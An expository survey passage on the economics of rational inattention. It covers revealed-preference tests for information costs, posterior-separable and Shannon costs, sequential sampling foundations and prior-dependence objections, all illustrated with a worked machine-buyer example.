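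The person may have learned more than this. If the mechanic graded machines A, B or C and the buyer bought after an A or a B, with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.7, the analyst would still calculate 0.8. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean prove that the true experiment is always at least as informative, in Blackwell's order, as the revealed one. The two are the same if more informative experiments cost strictly more, because an optimal decision-maker then acquires no signal that leaves her action unchanged.

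### Two conditions for any information cost

No Improving Action Switches applies to each decision problem separately and requires each action to be the best one available at its own revealed posterior. Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin showed that this condition characterises the choices of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected payoff, regardless of how well she chose what to learn.

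The buyer gains 1 from a sound machine, loses 3 on a faulty one and starts from an even prior. Suppose he buys 90 per cent of the sound machines and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. He is learning something, but his revealed posterior when he buys is only 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Buying at that belief pays 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so he should not have bought.

No Improving Attention Cycles requires that reassigning the experiments a person used in several problems among those problems does not raise the total expected payoff. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, a draft of the paper they published in 2015, give an example of a violation. Two states are equally likely. In the first problem, action a pays 10 in state 1 and action b pays 20 in state 2. The second problem replaces b with an action that pays only 10 in state 2.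 The person matches her action to the state two thirds of the time in the first problem and three quarters of the time in the second.

| | Her experiment from problem 1 | Her experiment from problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff in problem 1 | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Expected payoff in problem 2 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

She earned 17.50 in total, and swapping the experiments would have earned her 17.92. In problem 1 she passed up the better experiment although it was worth 1.25 more to her, so it must cost at least 1.25 more than the other. In problem 2 she chose it when it was worth only 0.83 more, so it can cost at most 0.83 more, and no cost satisfies both conditions.

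Caplin and Dean prove that a finite data set is consistent with some information cost if and only if it meets both conditions. To construct the cost, they treat experiments as goods to be allocated among decision problems and use the prices that would support the observed allocation. They also prove that whenever some cost fits, another fits in which more informative experiments never cost less, an uninformative experiment costs nothing, and a person can mix two experiments for at most the average of their costs, so such data cannot test these three assumptions. Caplin and Dean also construct data that meet both conditions but contradict the stronger assumption that more informative experiments always cost strictly more.

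### Axioms for the separable classes

Posterior separability restricts choices further. Caplin and colleagues characterised it in their 2017 draft with an axiom about experiments that share posteriors. Suppose that, at the same prior, a person's choices reveal the posteriors 0.8 and 0.4 in one problem and 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 in another. Then some menu must lead her to the second set of posteriors while she takes the same actions at 0.8 and 0.4 as in the first problem. With a posterior-separable cost, the analyst can find this menu by adding an action whose net utility touches the existing tangent line at 0.1. If the cost is the square of mutual information, the second experiment conveys a different amount of information and so has a different marginal cost, and the payoffs that led her to 0.8 and 0.4 in the first problem would no longer do so.

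Locally Invariant Posteriors holds whenever T does not depend on the prior. Caplin and colleagues take this property as an axiom to single out the uniform class. It requires that if a person's choices at one prior reveal certain posteriors, the same actions at the same posteriors are also optimal at any prior that is a weighted average of those posteriors.

Their axiom for the invariant class is Only Payoffs Matter, which the drafts call Invariance under Compression. It requires that choices stay the same when the analyst redescribes the states without changing the probabilities of the payoffs. For example, if a bad motor and a bad gearbox are equally bad for the buyer, listing them as separate states must not affect how often she buys a faulty machine.

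Residual variance fails this test. With a price of 2 and the first buyer's payoff of 1 for the right decision, the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25 when "faulty" is one state. When "faulty" is split into two equally likely states, the same experiment costs less, and the posteriors move to 0.833 and 0.167. The buyer then makes the right decision 83 per cent of the time instead of 75, only because the analyst has described the faults in more detail. The chi-squared cost passes this test but fails the other, because the posteriors it produces change with the prior.

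Caplin and colleagues prove in the 2022 article that only the Shannon cost passes both. The reason is easiest to see when T is a sum over states, T(γ) = Σ f(γ(ω)). Let x be the probability of a fault, and let r and 1 − r be the prior shares of motor and gearbox faults among all faults. If the buyer treats both faults alike, her posteriors keep these shares. With one faulty state, the curvature of T as probability moves between sound and faulty is f″(1 − x) + f″(x). With two faulty states, the second term becomes r² f″(rx) + (1 − r)² f″((1 − r)x).

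Only Payoffs Matter makes the two curvatures equal, and Locally Invariant Posteriors makes the same f apply whatever the prior shares r and 1 − r are. Writing g(x) for x² f″(x), the requirement is

g(x) = g(rx) + g((1 − r)x) for every r between 0 and 1.

The only positive functions that add up in this way have the form g(x) = κx. Then f″(x) = κ/x, so f(x) is κx ln x plus a linear term that doesn't affect the cost, and T is −κ times the entropy. For Caplin and Dean's generalised entropies, g(x) = κx^(2−ρ), which adds up only when ρ = 1.

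Information theorists had characterised entropy by axioms long before this, but their axioms, such as the one about learning in two stages, apply to the measure of uncertainty itself. Caplin and colleagues argue that these axioms have no direct counterpart in behaviour, whereas anyone can test Only Payoffs Matter by relabelling the states and watching what people do.

### A test for finite data

Denti wrote in 2022 that posterior separability still lacked a testable characterisation. Caplin and colleagues assume that the analyst sees choices from every menu at every prior, and that she sees all the optimal choices when the person is indifferent. They also assume that every posterior that gives each state positive probability appears in some problem, as does every experiment built from such posteriors. Their axiom about shared posteriors requires that a suitable menu exist, so an analyst who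 finds none among twenty menus can't tell whether the axiom is false or her data lack the right menu.

Denti's own condition strengthens No Improving Attention Cycles by letting the analyst move individual posteriors, rather than only whole experiments, from one problem to another. The total expected payoff must not rise under any reallocation that preserves the average posterior in each problem.

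Suppose the buyer's revealed posteriors are 0.64 and 0.36, each half the time, when the right decision is worth 1, and 0.8 and 0.4, as in the strict inspection, when it is worth 2. She is right 64 per cent of the time at the lower stake and 65 per cent at the higher one. Swapping the two experiments would lower her total payoff from 1.94 to 1.93, so she satisfies both of Caplin and Dean's conditions, and some information cost explains her choices.

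No posterior-separable cost can explain the buyer's choices in both problems. The belief 0.4 is a weighted average of 0.36, with weight 6/7, and 0.64, with weight 1/7. The analyst can move some probability from 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.64 in these proportions in the high-stakes problem, and make the opposite change in the low-stakes problem. For each unit of probability moved, the buyer gains 0.08 at the high stake and loses 0.04 at the low one. If her cost were posterior-separable, its total across the two problems would not change, because each posterior would occur as often overall as before. She would then be better off in total, so she can't have been maximising in both problems.

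Denti proves that this condition and No Improving Action Switches are together necessary and sufficient for a finite data set at one prior to fit a posterior-separable cost. In an appendix, he shows how to check the condition with a single linear program, which has only 40 variables for four menus of two actions. A version of the program that limits how much probability the analyst may move measures the severity of a violation. This measure doesn't distinguish a failure of posterior separability from a failure of the idea of an information cost altogether, because data that fail No Improving Attention Cycles also fail Denti's condition.

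Data from a single prior can't distinguish uniform posterior separability from the wider class. For the uniform class, Denti also allows the analyst to move posteriors between problems with different priors. One odd consequence is that if a person with an even prior learns the state for certain at some stake, she must also learn it for certain at every higher stake, however lopsided her prior is, although someone who is already almost sure might reasonably choose not to.

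If the menu never changes, the test across priors cannot rule out any choice of experiment, because Denti requires T only to be convex. T can then equal the menu's value function V, in which case every experiment gives the person the same net payoff and is therefore optimal. Locally Invariant Posteriors does restrict data from a single menu, because Caplin and colleagues assume that T is strictly convex.

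### Preferences over menus

An analyst may not be able to observe choices state by state. *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs* (de Oliveira, Denti and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the choices people make between menus before they learn anything. A person with high information costs will value a menu more if it is easy to choose from. The analyst can work out the person's prior and payoffs from these preferences over menus without observing the true state.

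Their axioms describe someone who expects to learn later at a cost. Adding options to a menu never makes it worse, because she can ignore them. Under another axiom, if a coin toss decides which of two equally good menus she will face, she would always like to see the coin land before she learns, because she can then study what matters for that menu instead of having to learn for both.

From such preferences the analyst can recover the whole cost function. Write W(F) for the value to the person of having menu F, after she has paid for the best experiment. No experiment Q can leave her with more than W(F), so it must cost at least its expected payoff minus W(F). The cost is the largest of these lower bounds:

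K(Q) = max over menus F of [Σ Q(γ) V_F(γ) − W(F)],

where V_F(γ) is the expected payoff of the best action in F at belief γ, and the maximum becomes a supremum if no single menu attains it. For the strict inspection at a Shannon price of 1, the ordinary decision to buy or walk away shows only that the cost is at least 0.65 − 0.620 = 0.030. A better menu pays 0.470 for buying a sound machine and −0.916 for buying a faulty one, and −0.223 and 0.182 for walking away from them. The buyer would pay exactly nothing for this menu, although the strict inspection would earn her 0.063 on it. The inspection therefore costs at least 0.063, and no menu gives a higher bound.

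This cost is unique, assuming that acquiring no information costs nothing, more informative experiments never cost less, and a mixture of experiments never costs more than the average of their costs. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (de Oliveira and Mensch, 2026) adds two axioms that make the cost posterior-separable.

Under Ignorance Equivalence, every menu has a single action that is worth as much as the menu and adds no value when included in it. For the buyer, the seller's offer of 0.620 for certain is such an action, so she is indifferent between having the offer alone, having the original menu and having both. The axiom rules out the squared mutual information cost, under which the original menu is worth 0.777. Any single action with the same value pays 0.777 on average at her prior. If she has both that action and the menu, she can toss a coin to decide whether to take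 the action or run her usual experiment. This halves the information and so cuts the cost to a quarter, leaving her with 0.797 on average after the cost.

The other axiom, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, requires that if two menus are each worth no more than the actions they share, combining them adds no value either. Ignorance Equivalence alone still allows a cost equal to the larger of two posterior-separable costs. A person could then alternate between an experiment with a high cost under one of them and an experiment with a high cost under the other, at a cost below the average of the experiments' separate costs. Actions that aren't worth adding separately could be worth adding together, which the second axiom excludes.

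It also excludes a few posterior-separable costs. In de Oliveira and Mensch's example, the prior is 0.5 and the cost of a belief γ is |γ − 0.5| + (γ − 0.5)², which has a kink at the prior. The person starts with an action that always pays nothing. One new action pays 1.1875 in state 1 and −1.3125 in state 2, and another has these payoffs reversed. With only one of them available, learning isn't worthwhile, because half of the learning she pays for would lead her back to the action that pays nothing. With both, she can learn the state with certainty at a cost of 0.75 and earn 1.1875, for a net gain of 0.4375.

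Without the kink, the tangent line at the prior would have only one slope. The net-utility curve of any new action that adds no value would stay on or below that line, so the same line would cover two such actions. At a kink the line can have different slopes, so each new action fits under a different line, and no single line with the same height at the prior covers both.

De Oliveira and Mensch prove that the two axioms hold exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and T has a mild smoothness property, joint-directional differentiability. With two states, this only requires T to be differentiable at the prior. With more states, T may have kinks, as long as there is no set of posteriors that average to the prior where the tangent plane could tilt in the same direction at all of them. Any differentiable T qualifies, which covers the costs in common use. If the cost takes the same form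 at every prior, the axioms give the uniform class, with T differentiable in the interior of the region where it is finite.

### How the analyst recovers T

State-dependent choices in a few problems put bounds on the cost. Suppose the buyer is right 70 per cent of the time when a right decision is worth 1 and 80 per cent of the time when it is worth 2. At the lower stake, the 80 per cent experiment would have earned her 0.1 more, but she did not choose it, so it costs at least 0.1 more than the 70 per cent experiment. At the higher stake she chose it and earned 0.2 more, so it costs at most 0.2 more. If she is also right 76 per cent of the time at a stake of 1.5, the bounds narrow to 0.12 and 0.17. Caplin and Dean derive the general bounds by chaining such comparisons through every sequence of problems in the data.

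As the stakes get closer together, the bounds converge. The extra cost of higher accuracy then equals the area between the curve of accuracy against stake and the accuracy axis. Economists recover a competitive firm's costs the same way, with price in place of stake and output in place of accuracy. Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov developed this analogy in 2020. As Caplin summarises it, attention costs determine a consumer's demand and welfare just as technology determines a firm's supply and profits.

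Denti uses the same idea for any menu. He scales the payoffs down towards those of a single fixed action and tracks how much the person's information is worth to her as the stakes grow. For the buyer with a Shannon price of 1, accuracy at stake x is e^x/(1 + e^x), compared with 0.5 if she guesses. The area between these two accuracies from x = 0 to x = 1 is 0.120. Adding the 0.5 she would get by guessing gives 0.620, the problem's value to her net of the cost. At a stake of 1 she is right 73.1 per cent of the time, so her experiment must cost 0.731 − 0.620 = 0.111. The analyst calculates all this from the accuracies, without assuming any form for T.

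Repeating this for every menu F gives W(F), and the formula above turns these values into the cost of every experiment. Denti shows that the analyst doesn't need to see every menu, as long as the menus she sees come arbitrarily close to all the others and she also sees the scaled-down versions of each. She can then determine T up to a constant and a linear term, which don't affect the cost. In their drafts, Caplin and colleagues had recovered the cost only for experiments that appear in the data, using No Improving Action Switches, No Improving Attention Cycles and their assumption that the data are complete.

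Both methods need a menu for every part of T. Symmetric problems at an even prior, like those in the 2013 experiment, contain no information about the cost of an experiment such as the strict inspection.

### When the payoffs are unknown

All the methods that use state-dependent choices assume that the analyst knows the payoffs. An experimenter can set payoffs in money and correct for risk aversion, but someone studying doctors or shoppers usually can't. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, study the reverse case, in which the analyst knows the cost exactly but nothing about the payoffs. They find that she can predict almost nothing about choices from a single menu.

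Suppose the buyer buys 40 per cent of sound machines and 10 per cent of faulty ones, and the analyst believes the buyer has a Shannon cost. The likelihood ratio equations then imply that, relative to walking away, buying a sound machine is worth κ ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.693κ and buying a faulty one is worth κ ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.099κ. Every κ therefore fits the choices, with payoffs scaled in proportion. A different T can fit them too. Under the cost with ρ = 2 and κ = 1, a gain of 1.66 from buying a sound machine and a loss of 2.93 from buying a faulty one explain the same choices equally well.

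Lipnowski and Ravid prove that this holds generally. For any information cost, every pattern of choices with a finite cost can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a pattern that is optimal for some payoffs. For example, the Shannon cost rules out a buyer who buys some sound machines and never a faulty one, but it allows one who buys a faulty machine once in a million times. If more informative experiments cost strictly more, there are at least as many states as actions, and the person can choose freely enough among experiments, the approximating choices can be the only optimal ones, so the result does not depend on indifference.

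Choices from several menus are more informative. Suppose a shopper chooses among three products, exactly one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. She picks the good product 57.6 per cent of the time and each of the others 21.2 per cent. An analyst who knows that the shopper's cost is Shannon with a price of 1 can calculate that the good product is worth ln(0.576/0.212) = 1 more to her than a bad one, and can then predict her choices when the shop runs out of the third product. If one of the remaining two is good, she will pick it 73 per cent of the time, and if neither is, she will pick each half the time.

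Lipnowski and Ravid extend this to a large class of smooth costs, many of which are not posterior-separable. When a person uses every action in every state, her choices reveal each action's payoffs up to an amount that varies with the state but is the same for all actions. That amount can't affect her decisions, so for costs steep enough near certainty, the choices from one menu usually determine the choices from every subset of it.

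The same reasoning gives a test of the cost. If two actions appear in two menus, the payoff difference that the analyst infers between them must be the same in both. Longer chains of menus, in which each menu shares an action with the next and the last shares one with the first, give further equations. Choices that violate any of these equations are inconsistent with the assumed cost, whatever the payoffs are.

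## Sequential learning, prior dependence and wider classes of cost (2017–2026)

We can infer T from choices, but this does not explain why the cost of information should be an average over posteriors. One explanation is that people learn sequentially. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald studied a tester who takes observations one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. If someone learns this way, and the running cost depends only on her current belief, her expected total cost is the expected change in a convex function of her belief.

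### Watching a dial

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, prove this for two states. Suppose the mechanic connects the machine to a dial. The needle drifts up by 1 an hour if the machine is sound and down by 1 an hour if it is faulty. Random jitter with a standard deviation of σ over an hour partly hides the drift. The buyer watches the needle, updates her belief p that the machine is sound, and can stop at any time. Watching costs c(p) an hour.

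Over a short time dt her belief moves a little. The expected movement is zero, by Bayes plausibility. The expected squared movement is [2p(1 − p)/σ]² dt, which is largest at a belief of 0.5 and close to zero near certainty. As with any small experiment, a smooth convex function T then rises on average by half its second derivative times the expected squared movement. Choose T so that this rise equals the cost of watching:

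½ T″(p) [2p(1 − p)/σ]² = c(p), which gives T″(p) = σ²c(p) / (2[p(1 − p)]²).

The expected rise in T then equals the cost over every short interval, and therefore over the whole period of watching. If Q is the distribution of her belief when she stops, the expected total cost is Σ Q(γ)T(γ) − T(μ). Since c depends only on her current belief, the same T works for every prior, so the cost is uniformly posterior-separable.

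Morris and Strack also show that every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors results from some stopping rule. To reach two given posteriors, the buyer watches until her belief first hits one of them. A distribution with more than two posteriors usually has several stopping rules, and all that end in finite time cost the same. The formula also gives the running cost that would produce any T with a second derivative. With two states, the argument therefore supports the whole smooth class, but it can't single out one T without an assumption about how the running cost varies with belief.

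Morris and Strack point out that it makes no difference whether a buyer commits to an experiment in advance or learns gradually and can change her plan partway. When T is the same at every prior, she wants the same two posteriors from any belief between them, a property called locally invariant posteriors. She therefore has no reason to stop before reaching one of them or to continue afterwards.

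### What the hour costs

In Wald's own model the running cost is constant. T is then (cσ²/2)L, where

L(γ) = γ ln[γ/(1 − γ)] + (1 − γ) ln[(1 − γ)/γ].

This is the expected log-likelihood ratio. It is 0 at a belief of 0.5 and 0.462 at beliefs of 0.269 and 0.731. If c and σ are both 1, a buyer who starts at 0.5 and watches until her belief reaches 0.269 or 0.731 needs 0.231 hours on average, or about 14 minutes. Since L is infinite at certainty, she would never finish if she watched until she was certain.

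The Shannon cost requires a running cost of 2κp(1 − p)/σ², which is proportional to the variance of the state at the current belief. An hour of watching costs 36 per cent as much at a belief of 0.9 as at 0.5, and 4 per cent as much at 0.99. Morris and Strack think a cost that falls as beliefs approach certainty may describe the burden of mental processing, but they find it less natural for gathering physical evidence.

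The two running costs can lead to very different learning. Suppose an investor divides one unit of consumption between two states, and her payoff is the logarithm of what she consumes in the state that occurs. She does best to give each state a share equal to its probability, so the value of a belief γ is γ ln γ + (1 − γ) ln(1 − γ), which is minus its entropy. With the Shannon cost, her payoff net of T is this value times 1 − κ. Whatever her prior, she learns the state for certain if κ is below 1 and nothing if κ is above 1. With a constant running cost and cσ²/2 = 0.2, an investor who starts from a belief of 0.5 stops when it reaches 0.835 or 0.165.

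When there are more than two states and a single needle drifts at a different rate in each, the needle's position and the elapsed time determine the buyer's posterior. The reachable posteriors therefore lie on a surface of at most two dimensions, and with four or more states she cannot reach most posteriors by watching the needle. Morris and Strack find the cost of the distributions of posteriors she can reach. For a constant running cost, it is again an expected change in log-likelihood ratios, with each pair of states weighted in inverse proportion to the square of the difference between their drifts, so states with similar drifts are the most costly to tell apart.

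### Choosing what to observe

The buyer at the dial decides only when to stop, but in *Rational Inattention with Sequential Information Sampling* (Hébert and Woodford, 2017), the person also chooses what to sample at each moment. Hébert and Woodford give conditions under which sampling in continuous time leads to the same choice frequencies as a one-off problem with a particular information cost. Mutual information is among the costs they can justify.

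Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, assign a direct cost to every experiment. A person who wants a certain experiment may split it into stages, let the later stages depend on earlier results, and discard information she doesn't need. The indirect cost is the lowest expected total cost of obtaining the experiment this way. They ask which cost functions can be indirect costs, and so cannot be lowered further by sequencing.

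Every uniformly posterior-separable cost passes this test. Suppose a first experiment leads from μ to interim beliefs γ₁, and a second leads to final beliefs γ₂. The first stage costs the average of T(γ₁) minus T(μ), and the second costs the average of T(γ₂) minus the average of T(γ₁). The interim terms cancel in the sum, so every sequence of experiments that produces the same distribution of final beliefs has the same total cost.

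The cancellation fails when T changes with the prior, because each interim belief is the prior for the next stage. Under the chi-squared cost, learning for certain whether a machine is sound costs 1 at any prior. Suppose the buyer is 90 per cent sure that it is sound. She can first run a test that proves the machine sound with probability 0.8 and otherwise lowers her belief to 0.5. This test costs 0.444. If her belief falls to 0.5, she can then learn the truth at a cost of 1. The expected total is 0.644, so she would not choose to learn the truth in a single step if she could do it in stages.

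Bloedel and Zhong prove that an indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable if and only if it satisfies a mild smoothness condition. This is the strongest argument for the class, but the condition on the direct cost is much more demanding. Learning through a stream of tiny, continuous pieces of evidence, like the needle's, must cost the person least, and all such streams that lead to the same result must cost her the same. If rare, decisive pieces of news cost less, her indirect cost is not uniformly posterior-separable.

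### States that are hard to tell apart

Sequential learning does not determine which states are hard to distinguish. The Shannon cost treats all pairs of states as equally hard to distinguish. Suppose the buyer wants a machine with more than five years of life left, thinks every remaining life from zero to ten years is equally likely, and gets 1 for the right decision. At a Shannon price of 1, she buys 73.1 per cent of the machines that will last five years and a day, and 26.9 per cent of those that will last a day less than five years. Her probability of buying jumps at the cutoff, although no real inspection could tell the two kinds of machine apart.

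Hébert and Woodford, in *Information Costs and Sequential Information Sampling*, proposed neighbourhood-based costs, which capture this "perceptual distance" and still summarise a process of sequential evidence gathering. The analyst sorts the states into overlapping neighbourhoods, and learning is costly only when it separates states within a neighbourhood. Suppose wear is light, moderate or heavy with equal probability, and the neighbourhoods are light with moderate and moderate with heavy. For each neighbourhood, the entropy of the belief conditional on the state lying there is multiplied by the probability that it does. The cost of a test is the expected fall in the sum of these terms. A test that reveals whether wear is light costs 0.462, while one that reveals whether it is moderate costs 0.924, because moderate wear has two close neighbours. The Shannon cost of both tests is 0.637.

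When the state is a continuous quantity θ, costs of this kind lead to a cost based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a probability changes with θ. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang 2025) studies this cost for a choice between two actions. If p(θ) is the probability of buying, the cost is proportional to the average of p′(θ)² / [p(θ)(1 − p(θ))]. A jump in p is infinitely costly, so the probability has to change gradually. With a uniform prior and a payoff that rises with θ, Zhang proves that the best p is S-shaped, with a single switch from convex to concave, unless the person learns nothing. This more realistic model gives up the axiom Only Payoffs Matter, since two machines with the same payoff may now differ in how easily the buyer recognises them.

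Bloedel and colleagues propose nested Shannon entropy, a simpler way to achieve the same result. The person first learns which group of similar states contains the true state, then learns about the states within that group.

### The same test at different priors

One objection to using the same T for all priors is that the cost of a test then varies with the prior, although the mechanic's work does not. The objection grows stronger as the prior approaches certainty. A test that is right 73.1 per cent of the time in either state has a Shannon cost of 0.111 nats at a prior of 0.5, 0.041 at 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99.

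Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, prove a formal version of this complaint. They start from a cost on experiments, as is usual in statistics, and give each distribution of posteriors the cost of the least costly experiment that produces it. They call a cost on posteriors experimental if it arises in this way. Such a cost must assign the same amount to a given experiment at every prior. So a cost is not experimental if it falls as the prior becomes more dogmatic, meaning that the prior puts more weight on a single state. This excludes the Shannon cost and every uniformly posterior-separable cost with a bounded T.

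Denti and colleagues prove that letting the buyer experiment in sequence doesn't remove the conflict, as long as each experiment has a price that doesn't depend on the buyer's beliefs. The dial shows why. At a constant running cost, the 73.1 per cent test takes 14 minutes on average at a prior of 0.99, just as it does at 0.5. To bring the cost close to zero, the hourly rate has to fall as the buyer's doubt falls. The sequential arguments for the Shannon cost allow this, and Denti and colleagues consider that freedom crucial to the arguments' conclusion.

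They accept that the difference is negligible for one person with a fixed prior. But it matters in games, where the prior is a belief about what another player will do. Their example is a bargaining game by Doron Ravid. A seller puts a price in a long contract, and a buyer who values the good at v decides how carefully to read it before accepting or refusing. Ravid used the Shannon cost and found that every price up to v can be an equilibrium. Suppose the good is worth 10 and the buyer is certain that the price is 4. Since she has no uncertainty to reduce, every experiment has zero cost, so she can check the contract and refuse any other price. The seller therefore asks for 4, as she expected.

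Ravid removed most of these equilibria with a refinement that considers what happens when the seller occasionally makes other offers. In the surviving equilibrium with trade, the seller asks for v and the buyer accepts with probability 1 − κ/v, which is 0.8 when the good is worth 10 and the price of information is 2. Denti and colleagues need no refinement with an experimental cost, because reading the contract is then costly even for a buyer who is sure what it contains. She would not read it, so the seller could raise the price unnoticed, and a price of 4 that everyone expects is no longer an equilibrium.

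They also propose a repair in which the analyst fixes a reference prior, such as the uniform one, and gives each experiment the cost it would have at that prior. The 73.1 per cent test then costs 0.111 nats whatever the agent's own prior. With the Shannon cost, the repaired version still yields a form of the logit rule.

The strength of the objection depends on what the cost represents. Sims had already distinguished running a clinical trial from the effort of taking in its result. Bloedel and Zhong make the same distinction between producing and processing information, and they consider mutual information the ideal cost of processing. A reader who strongly expects a certain message may well need less effort to take it in, so it is plausible that her processing cost falls as her doubt falls.

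Bloedel and Zhong add that even production costs should vary with the prior if the producer can work in stages, because the expected length of the work depends on which state is likely. They prove that, under regularity conditions, every nontrivial indirect cost depends on the prior. This answers the objection that a test should cost the same at all priors. The Shannon cost is still open to the other half of the objection, that the cost of a test should not disappear as its user becomes sure.

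### The log-likelihood-ratio cost

Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz took the experiment itself as their starting point in *The Cost of Information*. Their axioms describe production at a constant marginal cost. Two independent tests together cost the sum of what they cost apart, and a half chance of running a test costs half as much as running it. A more informative experiment never costs less, and a continuity condition rules out jumps. Together these determine the cost up to a list of weights:

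C(P) = Σ β(ω, ω′) D(P_ω ‖ P_ω′), the sum running over all ordered pairs of different states.

P_ω is the distribution of signals in state ω, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[P_ω(s)/P_ω′(s)] when ω is true. D measures the average evidence for ω over ω′ from one run of the experiment. The weight β(ω, ω′) is the cost per unit of that evidence, which can be high when the two states are similar.

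For a signal that is right with probability 3/4, both divergences are 0.549. With weights of one half, one observation costs 0.549 and two cost exactly twice as much, 1.099. With an even prior, the Shannon cost of the second observation is lower than that of the first.

The formula does not mention a prior, but Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior-separable cost at each one. The probability of signal s in state ω is γ(ω)Q(γ)/μ(ω), where γ is the posterior after s. Substituting this into the divergences gives a cost with

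T_μ(γ) = Σ β(ω, ω′) [γ(ω)/μ(ω)] ln[γ(ω)/γ(ω′)].

All the results for a single prior therefore apply, including the tangent line and the single posterior for each action. But the curves change with the prior, because μ(ω) appears in the denominator. Suppose both weights are 0.1 and the first buyer gets 1 for the right decision. From a prior of 0.5 she reaches the posteriors 0.755 and 0.245, and from 0.7 she reaches 0.738 and 0.285. Her posteriors are therefore not locally invariant when the cost of each test is held fixed across priors.

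The strict inspection passes 40 per cent of sound machines and 10 per cent of faulty ones, and the three approaches differ in the cost they assign to it at different priors. The weights in the last row are one half, and cσ²/2 is 1 in the second row.

| Cost of the strict inspection | Prior 0.1 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, κ = 1 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| Constant running cost | 0.235 | 0.269 | 0.303 |
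| Log-likelihood ratio | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

With a constant running cost, the inspection becomes more expensive as the machine becomes more likely to be sound, because reproducing it on the dial takes longer when the machine is sound. A buyer with a prior of 0.1 who faces the log-likelihood-ratio cost can therefore save 13 per cent by reproducing the inspection in tiny steps and buying each at its log-likelihood-ratio price, paying 0.235 on average. So the log-likelihood-ratio cost can't be the final cost for anyone who can work in stages.

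Bloedel and Zhong therefore replace the weight β(ω, ω′) with μ(ω) times a fixed weight and call the result Total Information. The μ(ω) cancels the denominator in T_μ, which leaves the same T at every prior and so makes the cost uniformly posterior-separable. At any given prior, the costs of independent tests still add up. Total Information is the only indirect cost with this property, and Bloedel and Zhong recommend it for the production of new information. With two states and equal weights, it is Wald's constant running cost. Wald's cost is also the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that can arise from a direct cost independent of the prior when there are two states, and no such cost exists with three or more.

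Another reason to leave the class appears when a producer can draw only from a fixed source, such as labels from a crowd of annotators, at a constant price each. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, ask what it costs per copy to produce a very large number of copies of an experiment H from a source E. In state ω the producer needs enough draws to match the evidence in H against every other state, so the state that demands the most draws fixes the number. The cost is proportional to

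Σ μ(ω) max over ω′ of D(H_ω ‖ H_ω′) / D(E_ω ‖ E_ω′).

With two states, the maximum is taken over a single term, and the formula becomes a weighted sum of divergences. With three, the maximum can make producing tests jointly cheaper than producing them separately. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound, to have a bad motor or to have a bad gearbox, and the source gives equally strong evidence on every pair of states. One test checks the motor and another, equally reliable, checks the gearbox. When the machine is sound, the same draws supply the evidence against both faults, so producing the two tests together costs a sixth less than producing them separately.

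The maximum is also not linear in mixtures, since choosing between the two tests by a coin toss costs less than the average of their costs. Bordoli and Iijima's *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (2025) gives axioms for this wider class of costs, in which a mixture may cost less than the average and two tests together may cost less than the sum of their separate costs.

### Costs that measure distance from a reference

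Mutual information is also a kind of average distance. It equals the average, over states, of the divergence of P_ω from the overall distribution of signals. Of all the distributions one could use as a reference point, the overall one makes this average smallest. Bloedel and colleagues keep the minimisation and change the measure of distance. Their f-information is

I_f(P) = min over m of Σ m(s) f(P₁(s)/m(s), …, Pₙ(s)/m(s)),

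where m is a distribution over signals and f is a convex function, equal to zero when every ratio is 1. Posterior-separable costs are the special cases in which f takes a particular form. In Csiszár information, f is instead an average over states of one function of a single ratio.

Csiszár information satisfies Only Payoffs Matter, because splitting a state into two with the same signals and payoffs leaves the average unchanged. It also allows accuracy to respond to stakes in more ways than the Shannon cost does. Bloedel and colleagues show that the response depends on the curvature of a function derived from f, measured the way economists measure risk aversion. The optimal choice probabilities resemble the logit rule, with m(a) in place of the overall probability of action a. Bloedel and colleagues interpret m(a) as the action's salience.

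Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, works out a one-parameter family of this type in which α = −1 is the Shannon case. For α = 3, the cost is (κ/2)(1/Z − 1), where Z is the sum over actions of the prior-weighted harmonic mean of each action's probabilities across the states. If the person ignores the state, Z is 1 and the cost is zero.

Suppose κ is set so that the first buyer is right 73.1 per cent of the time at a stake of 1, as she is with a Shannon price of 1. Doubling the stake raises her accuracy to 80.2 per cent and quadrupling it raises it to 85.7, compared with 88.1 and 98.2 under the Shannon cost. Subjects in experiments also respond less to stakes than the Shannon cost implies, and Ui's estimate of α from such data is around 3. Caplin and Dean's generalised entropies can produce a similarly weak response, but they make behaviour depend on how finely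 the analyst describes the states. Ui's costs avoid that, but they make posteriors change with the prior. When the buyer's prior rises from 0.5 to 0.6 with α = 3, her posterior on buying barely changes, from 0.731 to 0.734, while her posterior on walking away falls from 0.269 to 0.135.

A person with α = 3 may also rule out some states. In an example by Ui, three states are equally likely and κ is 1. Action a pays 2, 1 and −7 in the three states, action b pays 1, 2 and −8, and a safe action always pays 0. The best plan chooses a half the time in state 1, b half the time in state 2, and the safe action otherwise. So when she takes a, she is certain that the state is 1. In state 2, a would pay more than the safe action, but she never chooses it there because b pays more. Under the Shannon cost, she would choose every action she uses with positive probability in every state.

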